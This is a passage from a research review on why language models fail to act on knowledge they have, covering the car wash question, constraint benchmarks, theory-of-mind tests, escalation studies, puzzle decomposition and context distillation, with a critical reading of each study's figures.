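In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a smaller knowing-doing gap carries over. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions about scientific papers by first drafting a plan and then following it. The plan works like an instruction that the model writes for itself. The model learned first by imitating examples, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded the plan and the answer separately. Compared with ordinary imitation training, the full method cut searches and other actions by 31% but raised the rate of correct answers by only about 1.5%.

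The researchers then gave the trained model a version of the bandit test from *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, with three buttons and the UCB formula supplied in the prompt. The model reasoned correctly in 16.5% of cases, and in 8.3% it both reasoned correctly and chose the best button. Its conditional execution rate was therefore 50.3% (8.3/16.5), compared with 41.6% (5.7/13.7) for the original Qwen model.

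Learning to follow plans about papers also appears to have made the model more likely to act on its own calculations, but the figures for correct reasoning are strangely low. Ranking three buttons at random would put the right one first about a third of the time, twice as often as either model reasoned correctly. In the original bandit test, Gemma 2 27B gave the right button the highest score about 90% of the time.

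Wang and colleagues don't explain how they graded the reasoning. They may have required accurate scores for every button, or counted responses without readable scores as wrong. The prompt also omits the value of the constant that sets the size of the formula's bonus for rarely tried buttons. A model could therefore apply the formula correctly with a different constant and get different scores from the researchers.

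This makes the conditional rates hard to interpret. Both rely on a small and possibly unusual set of cases, and the two models may have reasoned correctly in different ones. Random choices would be right about a third of the time, so even the trained model was not very far above chance. The researchers ran the bandit test only on the original model and the fully trained one. Testing a version trained on the same papers without plans would show whether the improvement came from learning to follow a plan or from any training on paper reading.

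Evidence from other agents is less encouraging. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) finds that agents often discover something useful in their environment but don't use it, and that changing how they run at test time doesn't fix this. The paper compares a model trained on command-line tasks with one trained on repairing software. Each model made more use of its discoveries in its own domain than the other model did. The paper concludes that the habit of using discoveries doesn't transfer, but the comparison shows only that training in the same domain helps more. Training in another domain could still have some effect.

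However, the model trained on the more varied command-line tasks made use of what it found more often than a model trained narrowly on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. When the researchers gave each model ten attempts per AppWorld task, the rates were 41.5% and 29.8%. Varied training may therefore also help models act on information, as it helped Tk-Instruct on new tasks.

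## Does better instruction following reduce reliance on surface heuristics?

Constraint training makes models better at meeting requirements stated in a prompt. But people leave out many requirements that seem too obvious to mention, and a model that reacts to a salient cue can miss these while following every instruction in the prompt.

### The car wash question

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, trace the best-known example to February 2026. A Mastodon user told four leading models that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The cue is the short distance, which normally favours walking. The unstated constraint is that the car has to be at the car wash, so the right answer is to drive.

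*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026), by the AI company Opper, put the same question to more models. Each model answered once, and 42 recommended walking, usually because it saves fuel and is better for the environment. The 11 that correctly said "drive" included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a longer test of ten runs, only five models were right every time.

The models seem to have substituted a different task, choosing the best way to cover 50 metres. None of them broke an explicit instruction, because the user asked them to choose between walking and driving, and "walk" is one of the options. Better instruction following would prevent the mistake only if it included working out what the user's goal requires.

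### How much does the distance matter?

Li and colleagues measured the pull of the distance in six open-weight models: four sizes of Qwen3, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-OSS-20B. They moved the car wash to 100 metres away and made each model answer at once, then compared the probabilities of the two answers:

decision score = ln(probability of "walk") − ln(probability of "drive")

A positive score means the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". The lowest average score was 2.2, for Qwen3.5 27B, which makes "walk" about nine times as likely as "drive". Qwen3 4B averaged 13.8, which makes "walk" roughly a million times as likely. All six models had positive scores for every phrasing of the question.

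The researchers then replaced one part of the question at a time. They might change the goal from getting the car washed to buying a coffee, or the distance from 100 metres to 100 kilometres. The comparison was

influence ratio = change in score from replacing the distance / change in score from replacing the goal

with both changes taken as positive numbers. The first version of the paper reports ratios of 8.7 to 38, so the distance appeared to matter far more than the reason for the trip.

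Results in a revised version of the paper make these figures look less reliable. The figures come from replacing each phrase with one that has the opposite implication, and 100 kilometres is an extreme change. When the researchers blanked out the phrases instead, the ratios for the same models ranged from 1.3 to 37. With vaguer phrases, such as "not far from my home", the ratios ranged from 1.2 to 19. The distance mattered more than the goal in every case, but by very different amounts. Li and colleagues now treat the ratios only as a ranking.

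In another test, which is easier to interpret, they varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A person going for coffee should walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far, but a person washing a car should drive at any distance. The models' scores changed with distance in much the same way for both trips. Qwen3 32B, for example, first preferred driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop. The goal of washing the car did push the model towards driving, but the model still preferred walking when the car wash was close.

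The revised version adds GPT-OSS-120B, which preferred driving to the car wash even at 10 metres. But its preference for driving still grew with distance, as it did when the destination was a coffee shop. When asked about replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away, the model chose driving under only four of six phrasings. A model can therefore answer the car wash question correctly and still rely on distance.

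These models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so the scores measure their first inclinations, which a model might correct if it could reason before answering.

### Five hundred similar questions

To see whether the problem goes beyond car washes, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark. Its questions use four kinds of cue: an option is near, quick or cheap, or its name sounds right. The unstated constraints are of five kinds:

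| Constraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre, so it can't make the trip |
| Scope | The petrol station doesn't repair tyres |
| Procedure | The shop has already closed |

The researchers put 500 questions to 14 models, ten times each, and counted a question as correct only if all ten answers were right. Scores ranged from 49.6% for Qwen3 32B to 74.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Questions about presence were the hardest, averaging 44%.

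The models were right 70% to 86% of the time when each answer was scored separately. Li and colleagues attributed the difference to inconsistent answering, but inconsistency explains only part of it. If every question had been equally hard for Gemini, which was right 86% of the time, it would have answered about 22% of them correctly ten times in a row. It did so on 75%, so most of its mistakes must have come from a minority of questions.

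The 500 questions behind the 75% ceiling include 30 controls and 141 questions from which the researchers had removed the constraint, so the ceiling also doesn't measure how often models resist a misleading cue. On the 142 basic questions where the constraint applied, Gemini got 84.5% right in all ten runs and GPT-OSS-120B got 44.4%.

A small hint, such as emphasis on the words "my car" or a statement that the user wants the car washed "at the car wash", seemed to help. Accuracy was 59.2% on questions without a hint and 74.5% on questions with one. Li and colleagues concluded that the models have the relevant knowledge but don't use it unprompted.

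However, the two sets of questions were not matched. The published percentages are consistent with 37 questions with a hint and 348 without. A constraint applied in fewer than 348 questions overall, so the set without a hint must have included some in which it didn't. Some of the 15 points may therefore come from differences between the questions.

### Correct answers that come from caution

A model that always recommended driving would get every car wash question right without considering where the car needs to be. To detect this, Li and colleagues rewrote the questions so that the constraint no longer applied. In one rewrite, the user only needs to pick up a gift card from the car wash, so walking is better.

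Twelve of the 14 models did worse on these questions, while the two GPT-OSS models improved. Llama 4 Scout fell the most, from 66.9% to 28.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 81.7% to 46.8%. Many of the correct answers to the original questions may therefore have come from a general preference for the more cautious option.

The rewrites differed from the originals by an average of ten words, so a model might have responded to something other than the missing constraint. For the revised version, Li and colleagues made a stricter set of 100 scenarios, called CORE-100. The two versions of each scenario differ in a single fact and by at most two words in length. In an invented example, the user might want new tyres for "the car at home" in one version and "the car at the garage" in the other. The researchers kept only scenarios in which human raters clearly preferred opposite actions in the two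 versions.

They tested ten models in July 2026, sampling each prompt seven times and using a program to read off the chosen option. The share of correct answers was:

| Model | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Presence constraint applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 88.3% | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 81.6% | 100% |
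| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 80.8% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 77.4% | 69% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.1% | 75.1% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 76.3% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 60.6% | 28% |

To combine the first two columns, the researchers use a measure called selectivity:

selectivity = how often the model respects the constraint when it applies − how often it acts as if the constraint applied when it doesn't

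A model that always outputs "drive" has a selectivity of 0, and a perfect model has 1. GPT-5.4 scores 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.61, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 0.88.

The human raters scored 0.87. They respected the constraint in 96.5% of ratings when it applied, but also in 9.8% when it didn't. The comparison with models is biased in favor of people, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. Even so, the raters' errors suggest that some of the models' mistakes on the altered questions come from real ambiguity.

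The best models in this test had therefore largely solved the problem, at least for short everyday questions with two options, but others had not. GPT-5.4 was right every time on four of the five kinds of constraint, but only 47% of the time when something had to be present. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. The results don't cover models released after July 2026.

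The original car wash question is now a poor test of newer models, because many of them may have encountered it before. On a later Opper page, one model's answer includes, as support, that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass the test.

### Is the constraint known but unused?

In August 2026 three of the researchers published a follow-up, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, arguing that models often represent a constraint internally without letting it affect their decision. They used an earlier set of 100 scenarios, each in four versions:

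- **Active:** the constraint applies, but the prompt doesn't mention it.
- **Removed:** the constraint no longer applies.
- **Explicit:** the prompt states the constraint in an added sentence.
- **Salience control:** the prompt has an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place.

The last version, with the irrelevant sentence, is a control because any added sentence might make a model read more carefully. If the explicit sentence helps and the irrelevant one doesn't, the benefit comes from the explicit sentence's content.

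The follow-up found two opposite failures among 14 models. Seven were at least ten points more accurate on the active version than on the removed one, which suggests that they apply constraints too readily. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B were at least ten points less accurate on the active version, so they more often missed a constraint that applied. For the other five, accuracy on the two versions differed by less than ten points.

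The researchers then applied linear probes to two open-weight models. The probes distinguished the active version from the removed one in 94.5% of cases for Qwen3 14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. To test whether the models use this information, the researchers used activation patching. They copied the last token's hidden state from the explicit version into a run on the active version and measured the change in the odds of the correct answer.

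In Qwen3 14B, the patch raised the average score in favour of the correct answer from 1.40 to 7.78, increasing the odds from about 4:1 to about 2,400:1. It lowered the score on the removed version by only 0.84. In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch had almost no effect on either version.

The Qwen result is good evidence that something in the explicit version's hidden state can change the decision, but that something may not be the constraint. The researchers patched the model about two thirds of the way through its layers, where the last token may already contain a decision to drive. But if the patch had only copied that decision, it should also have pushed the model strongly towards driving in the removed version, and it didn't.

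Patching may have failed to change GPT-OSS-20B's answer because the model doesn't use its information about the constraint. The researchers acknowledge that the information could instead affect the answer at other layers or tokens. Qwen3 14B was also one of the five models between the two failures, although the paper presents the patching as separating them. The researchers patched no model that applied constraints too readily, so the internal cause of that failure remains unknown.

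The division of models into two groups also looks unstable. GPT-OSS-120B was the clearest example of a model that missed constraints, with 68.6% correct on the active version and 87.2% on the removed one. On the stricter CORE-100 scenarios, it scored 87.4% and 76.3%, which would put it in the opposite group. The same model can also show both failures. GPT-5.4, for example, often overlooked the need for an object to be present, but it also respected constraints that no longer applied.

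### Telling a model to act against a habit

In the car wash question, the model has to infer that the usual answer is wrong. A simpler test is to tell the model explicitly to depart from the usual task. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) tested this on five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The instructions were to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a maths problem.

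Each model also did every task in the ordinary way, so the researchers could leave out questions it couldn't answer. Their failure rate is

failure rate = (questions with the usual answer under both instructions) / (questions answered correctly under the ordinary instruction)

This is similar to the test by Murthy and colleagues, in which models had to make a small change to an answer they could already give. For multiple choice and sentiment, the failure rate is one minus the conditional execution rate, because any answer except the usual one satisfies the instruction. In maths, a model could avoid the usual answer and still fail to double it correctly, so the failure rate may undercount how often the model fails to follow the instruction.

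The results for one dataset from each task were:

| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Film review sentiment | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest models could do the reading and sentiment tasks but almost always gave the usual answer even when told not to. Their ordinary accuracy on the film reviews was already 82%, compared with 92% for the largest model, so greater competence can't explain most of the improvement in following the unusual instruction. The gap between what the models know and what they do narrows with size.

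The arithmetic failure rates for small models are much less reliable because they are based on very few cases. Under the ordinary instruction, the 0.8B model solved only about 16 of the 180 problems and the 2B model about 11. The largest model solved 97% of the problems but left more of its answers undoubled than the 9B model did. Farajidizaji and Raina don't explain why.

The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning mode. For multiple choice and sentiment, they read the answer from the first token's probabilities. A model therefore had to find the correct answer and reject it without writing anything first. A small model might do better with written reasoning, since it could name the usual answer before choosing another.

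These results suggest that larger models in this family can override a habit when given exact instructions for doing so. The results don't show how much of this ability comes from instruction tuning, because the researchers didn't test the base models.

### Do models read the instruction or react to a cue in it?

A model could also follow an unusual instruction by reacting to a single word, which would replace one surface heuristic with another. For example, the word "incorrect" might make it avoid the most likely option, whatever the rest of the sentence says.

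Tests by Farajidizaji and Raina give some reason for concern that instruction following can depend on wording. They used three versions of each instruction that asked for the same thing. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9B model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. With only three versions, the highest and lowest rates must have been at least 82 points apart, so the model could follow the instruction well in one wording and almost never follow it in another. The 27B model varied by only about one point on the same sentences.

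*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021) raised this doubt about earlier models. Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick trained models on a few examples of judging whether one sentence implies another, and varied the accompanying instruction. Models often learned as quickly with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with good ones. Instruction-tuned models of the time also did well with misleading instructions. The models may have recognised a familiar task from the pair of sentences and carried it out regardless of the instruction.

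In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), Webson, Pavlick and two colleagues gave models and people irrelevant and misleading instructions. When the instruction was irrelevant, people, like the models, worked out the usual task and did it well, so a model's good score in this case is weak evidence that it doesn't understand instructions. When the instruction was misleading, people did what it said, while the models tended to carry on with the usual task. Farajidizaji and Raina later found the same failure in small Qwen models, but its low rates in the 27B model they tested suggest that the 2023 result no longer holds for every instruction-tuned model.

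In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues tested whether examples could override a label's usual meaning. They reversed the labels, so that positive reviews were marked "negative" and negative ones "positive". Small models mostly ignored the reversal, whereas large ones could follow it. Instruction tuning made models better at learning what a label meant from examples, but it strengthened their reliance on the label's usual meaning even more.

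This last result counts against the idea that instruction tuning generally weakens prior associations. It is consistent with the success of Qwen3.5 27B, because that model had a written instruction to reverse the sentiment, while the models in the 2023 study had to infer the reversal from examples. Tuning may make a model more likely to override a prior association when told to, but less likely when it has to infer the need to do so from examples. The experiments used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

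### Naming the trap

If someone adds "the car has to be there" to the car wash question, a model only has to apply a constraint stated in the prompt. On the CORE-100 scenarios, stating the constraint raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from about 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. All ten models reached at least 95%. Irrelevant clauses of similar length had almost no effect, so the gain came from the content of the clause.

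The average gain was about 5 points, much less than the 15 points from hints in the original benchmark, mainly because several models were already close to 100%. The weaker models evidently can respect these constraints, and stating one corrects the answer. But whoever states the constraint must already have noticed it, and the model may rely on distance just as much in the next question.

A general instruction would be more useful because the user wouldn't need to know what the model is likely to miss. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues told three models to list the conditions the user's goal requires before answering. This raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 9 points and GPT-5.4's by 6, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly changed. They also cite an experiment by Jo in which a more structured prompt raised one model's accuracy on the car wash question from 30% to 85%.

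Llama improved on only one of the two types of question. When a question counted as correct only if all ten answers were right, the instruction raised Llama's score from 28.4% to 58.2% on questions with the constraint removed, but lowered it from 66.9% to 57.0% on questions where the constraint applied, which it was meant to improve. GPT-5.4 improved on both types.

Even that improvement largely disappeared on the stricter scenarios. Li and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, general instructions to think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, an increase of 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps.

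GPT-5.4 is the most informative case because it missed 8.4% of the constraints that applied, and nearly all of those required something to be present. Listing the necessary conditions raised its accuracy by only 0.4 points, even though this should have been ideal for fixing such errors. It also made GPT-5.4 follow constraints that no longer applied about 5 points more often. The model either failed to list the presence of the car as a condition or listed it and ignored it, and the published scores don't distinguish between the two.

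Li, Krishnan and Padman report far more damage from such prompts. Across ten models, the prompts produced average gains of only 1 to 4 points when the constraint applied, but widened the difference between the active and removed versions by 42 to 48 points. They conclude that prompts make models mention a constraint more often whether or not it applies.

The size of this effect is in doubt. In the follow-up, thinking step by step appeared to greatly reduce DeepSeek R1's performance, but on the stricter scenarios it made the model only about 1 point more likely to apply a removed constraint. The follow-up also reports that accuracy on the removed version fell sharply when models had a set budget for reasoning. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 76% to 17%, even though it has no adjustable budget, so the setting had no effect on it. Something else must have changed, perhaps the way the answers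 were graded. One accuracy in the same results is negative, which is impossible.

The follow-up used a language model to grade every answer, and such judges can make systematic mistakes. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to questions from which they had removed a constraint. When they gave it a description of the original constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without the description, it agreed with the program every time. The follow-up may have had a similar problem, but its paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

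None of these experiments trained a model to follow instructions better and then measured its reliance on cues. In the bandit test, reinforcement learning reduced a small model's preference for frequently pressed buttons, but it rewarded good choices rather than following instructions. A direct test would compare a model's selectivity on CORE-100 after constraint training and after equally long training without constraints. If constraint training made the model rely less on distance or cost, selectivity would rise on prompts that mention neither the constraint nor the need to look for one. If accuracy rose only when the constraint applied, the training might just have made the model more cautious.

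## What closes the gap where instructions fall short?

On the car wash questions, telling a model the condition it had missed helped more than telling it to look for one. Other remedies also supply something from outside the model, such as a fact, a solved example, a program or a different decision-maker. Which remedy helps depends on what went wrong.

### Facts and how to apply them

A model that gets a hard question wrong may lack a fact or may fail to apply one. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes by making knowledge harder to apply without changing what knowledge a question requires. They took questions from Korean exams and teaching materials and had GPT-5.5 list the facts and rules behind each one. GPT-5.5 then wrote new multiple-choice questions that required only the listed facts and rules. After automatic checks and human review, 287 questions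 remained.

At the middle level, one rule applies, but the model has to work out that the case meets its condition. At the hardest level, two or more rules seem to fit and the model has to choose between them. In one of the hardest questions, an analyst seals fire debris in a container, warms it in a water bath, and hangs a piece of activated carbon above the debris to collect vapour. The analyst later puts the carbon in a solvent. The water bath suggests steam distillation and the solvent suggests solvent extraction, but the right answer is adsorption, because the carbon captured the vapour.

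Eight models answered each question on its own, then with three statements of relevant knowledge, and then with further statements about how that knowledge applies. GPT-5.4 wrote the statements from the list of facts without seeing the questions. With the knowledge supplied, every model except Aya Expanse 32B got between 83.3% and 100% of the middle-level questions right. The same seven models got between 62.7% and 94.3% at the hardest level, where the full results were:

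| Model | Question only | With knowledge | With knowledge and its application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.3% | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.8% | 89.5% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 68.9% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.3% | 81.3% | 87.6% |
| K-EXAONE | 45.5% | 75.6% | 87.1% |
| A.X K1 | 37.3% | 64.6% | 79.9% |
| Solar Open | 28.2% | 62.7% | 77.0% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 23.4% | 36.8% | 50.7% |

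The application statements added between 2.9 and 15.3 points. The gain was statistically significant for every model except GPT-6.1 Sol, which had only 12 wrong answers left to correct. For every model except Aya, the statements removed between a third and a half of the remaining errors. They also introduced some new errors. A.X K1, for example, corrected 47 answers but got 15 wrong that it had previously got right.

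The knowledge helped most of the weaker models much more than the application statements did. Much of their shortfall therefore came from missing knowledge, which following instructions more faithfully would not supply.

It is less clear that the rest was a failure to apply knowledge. On the fire question, A.X K1 first chose the headspace method, which analyses the gas above a sample. When given definitions of all four methods, it switched to solvent extraction. It chose adsorption only after being told that the method depends on how the vapour is recovered, not where, and that capture on an adsorbent before transfer to a solvent counts as adsorption. These statements nearly give the answer. A rule for choosing between rules is also knowledge, so the application statements may have filled gaps that the three knowledge statements left.

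Kim and colleagues also found that repeating what a model already knows may help. On the original exam questions, K-EXAONE and Solar Open sometimes stated the correct rule but misjudged when it applied. Putting the required knowledge in the prompt corrected 76% of these errors for K-EXAONE and 79% for Solar Open. But the supplied knowledge may have been more precise than the model's own, and some answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway.

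### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

A model's failure to apply what it knows is easier to see in tasks that need no specialist knowledge. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested whether models use what they recognise about other people's beliefs in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. One of their tests, SimpleToM, uses very short stories in which a character lacks some information. In an invented example, the milk in a sealed carton has gone off, and Ana takes the carton to the till. The model has to say whether Ana knows the milk is off, whether she will pay for it or complain, and whether her behaviour is reasonable.

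In three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, accuracy was between 21.0 and 71.9 points lower on the questions about behaviour and reasonableness than on the question about knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified what the character knew in 99.4% of cases but correctly predicted the behaviour in only 28.9%. Every question has two options, so guessing would be right half the time, and Llama's lower score means it favoured the wrong answer. It may have substituted a different task, predicting what someone who knew about the milk would do. Saxena and colleagues report similar errors in their tests, where predictions follow the facts of the story and not what the character could know.

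They tried several remedies on the same questions. One was a reminder in the prompt about the character's mental state. Another was to include an answered question from a related story as a demonstration. They also used that answered question for test-time training, which briefly changes a model while people are using it. They added a small set of adjustable weights to the model, trained them for a few steps on the answered question, and reset them before the next story. The scores, averaged over all three kinds of question, were:

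| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 69.4% | 57.6% |
| Reminder | 65.5% | 77.0% | 64.1% |
| Demonstration | 59.8% | 62.4% | 66.7% |
| Test-time training | 54.2% | 70.8% | 58.9% |
| Reminder and test-time training | 67.7% | 82.5% | 65.4% |

The reminder, a short instruction, improved every model more than test-time training did. Adding the training to the reminder gained another 1.3 to 5.5 points. The reminder was the best single remedy for two of the three models, but GPT-OSS-20B did better with a demonstration.

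Average accuracy sometimes rose while accuracy on one kind of question fell. The demonstration raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour from 28.9% to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on reasonableness from 26.2% to 14.0%. Even with the reminder and test-time training together, Llama averaged 51.7% on these two kinds of question, about the same as guessing. It predicted behaviour much better than before (69.7%) but still usually misjudged whether the behaviour was reasonable.

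According to Saxena and colleagues, such improvements show that an ordinary test underestimates what a model can achieve, but not that the model already had all the knowledge it needed, because an answered question can supply some of it. An error that persists after every remedy also doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

DynToM, a harder test, covers beliefs and feelings that change over several scenes. Giving the models a correct table of each character's mental states raised Qwen's accuracy only from 35.7% to 42.2%, Llama's from 19.7% to 22.0% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 13.0% to 14.5%. Since the models already had the correct mental states, they may have lacked a method for reasoning about how those states change.

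### Taking the decision away from the model

A model could also avoid mistakes by recognising what it is bad at and asking for help. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this on 16 models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model first answered questions in eight domains, such as arithmetic and social reasoning. Domains where a model scored below its own median counted as weak. The model then worked on tasks with two parts from different domains, and could answer each part itself, use a tool, or pass the part on.

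The confident failure rate is the share of weak-domain parts that a model answered by itself and got wrong. Wang measured it under four conditions. The other columns below come from a subset of 11 models and cover all domains, and the last one assumes that whoever receives an escalated part always gets it right:

| Condition | Confident failures | Parts escalated | Parts correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
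| No information | 60.0% | 10.2% | 42.6% |
| Model sees its own scores | 60.5% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% | 23.5% | 52.3% |
| A program routes weak domains elsewhere | 14.3% | 54.3% | 75.3% |

Including the models' own scores in the prompt did not reduce their confident failures, which is good evidence of a knowing-doing gap. Explicitly instructing the models to act on the scores helped, but they still answered many questions they should have skipped.

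External routing cut confident failures by 76%, but that figure overstates its benefit. A part counts as a confident failure only if the model answers it alone, so a program that escalated everything would reduce the rate to zero. External routing sent over half of the parts elsewhere, and 38.7% of the escalations were unnecessary because the model would not have failed. Several other analyses in the paper give smaller reductions, between 53% and 62%.

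The share of correct results is a better measure of the benefit, and it depends on the people and tools that receive the difficult parts. In a separate sample of 540 escalated parts, they were right only 50.2% of the time. Wang estimates that routing parts to help of this quality would raise the share of correct results from 37.3% to 47.5%, although the models themselves would be no better at acting on what they know.

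### Protecting each step of a long procedure

Execution slips in a long procedure need different remedies. Reasoning before each answer can help, as it did with Qwen3's running totals. Another option is decomposition, which splits the work into small pieces and gives each to a fresh copy of the model.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues had used. It supplied the optimal strategy for both puzzles, not just a search procedure, so it measures execution better.

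In strict decomposition, the model receives only the instructions and the current position, and makes one move. Earlier mistakes can't serve as bad examples because they aren't in its context. This generally worked better than writing the whole solution at once, but a wrong move still ruins the attempt, because the next copy of the model treats the position it receives as correct.

Asking for each move several times and taking a vote can correct occasional slips. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at any step, so a vote would usually pick the right move. On Checker Jumping, however, the model was almost perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. If a model chooses the same wrong move 60% of the time, adding votes makes that move more likely to win.

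The method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD), works as follows:

1. The model predicts the next move several times. If every prediction agrees, the program makes that move.
2. If the predictions differ, the model writes out the next eight moves from the current position and also from the position before it.
3. The program discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made.
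4. It counts which move the remaining sequences propose for the current step and continues until one is three votes ahead.

Looking ahead helps because a wrong move can lead to a dead end a few moves later, and the model may notice this and correct itself. Starting from the previous position also helps in some cases. GPT-5.2 could make some difficult moves after writing an easier one, but failed when it had to begin with them.

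With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 checkers on each side, which take 195 moves, whereas strict decomposition failed beyond 11 on each side. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of those with 17 on each side, which take 323 moves. LEAD does not undo moves, so it catches a mistake only before the program makes the move, and only when the predictions disagree. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the program accepts it.

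It also requires many predictions. In these experiments, each move started with as many predictions as there were checkers on each side. The 195-move puzzle, with 13 checkers per side, therefore needed 2,535 initial predictions, plus any extra ones for disputed moves.

### Running the model's own code

Writing a program avoids most of this work. In Lawsen's trials, models usually wrote correct code for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, whose solution takes 32,767 moves. A model that got each move right 99.99% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of writing them all out correctly, but the code needs just a few lines, which a computer can run repeatedly without error. An interpreter could also have done the decimal arithmetic that GPT-4 guessed at when it followed textbook algorithms.

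Decomposition and code make slips less likely to spoil the result, but they don't change the method, so they help only when the method is right. A model that sorts words by their first letter when told to use the last could write a program that also sorts by the first letter. It is also not obvious how to write a program that decides whether Ana will pay for the milk.

### Training a model to act as if the instruction were there

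If a longer prompt helps, developers can use context distillation to try to keep its benefit without including it every time. This method trains the model to imitate, without the prompt, its own behaviour with the prompt. Like the reinforcement learning on bandits, and unlike steering, it changes the model's weights.

Suppose a model sorts words more accurately when the prompt tells it to write each word's last letter first. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees this extra instruction. Another copy, the student, sees only the request to sort by last letter. Training changes the student's weights to reduce

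loss = average over tokens of the difference between the teacher's and the student's predictions

After training, the student should write down the letters without being told to.

The result depends on whether the teacher or the student writes the training text. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes it, so the student trains on good examples but isn't trained to continue its own, less perfect text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher predicts what should come next at each point. If the student starts sorting by the first letter, the teacher can only show how to continue from there.

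*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared on-policy and off-policy distillation on maths problems, using models with 4 to 10 billion parameters. The teacher's prompt included a lesson that the model had drawn from an earlier attempt and a reference solution. On-policy distillation worked better on problems that the student already solved more than 60% of the time, and kept much of the lesson's benefit. On problems that the student had failed in all 128 attempts, on-policy distillation produced almost no improvement, while off-policy distillation still improved the student substantially.

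A student that often solves a problem must have at least part of a working method, so on-policy distillation seems better suited to a knowing-doing gap. The problems it failed on all 128 attempts look more like cases where it lacks a method and needs to see the teacher's work. The distinction between the two isn't exact, because a model might know a method and still never use it.

Hao and colleagues propose a compromise in which the teacher rewrites only the part where the student went wrong, and the student trains on the rewrite. They report improvements over the best competing methods of 5.65% in maths, 2.65% in coding, 5.60% in the WebShop shopping simulation and 7.46% in ALFWorld's household chores.

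The teacher also limits what distillation can achieve. The teacher is the same model with more text in its prompt, so if it doesn't follow an instruction in that prompt, the student has nothing useful to imitate. Someone also has to provide the text, or the feedback from which the model writes it. Distillation can therefore make the benefit of a good prompt last, but it doesn't by itself make the model better at following new instructions.

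### The remedies compared

The gains below come from different tests and models, so their sizes aren't comparable between rows.

| Failure | Remedy | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a fact | State it in the prompt | Seven of eight models reached 83.3–100% on middle-level questions (Kim and colleagues) | Someone has to know which fact is missing |
| The model misapplies a rule or picks the wrong one | State how the rules apply | Gains of 2.9–15.3 points on the hardest questions (Kim and colleagues) | The hint can come close to giving the answer |
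| The model recognises a belief but doesn't use it | Remind it of the character's mental state | Overall gains of 6.5–14.0 points (Saxena and colleagues) | Very cheap, but many errors remain |
| The same failure, after a reminder | Add test-time training | A further 1.3–5.5 points (Saxena and colleagues) | An answered question and new training for each story |
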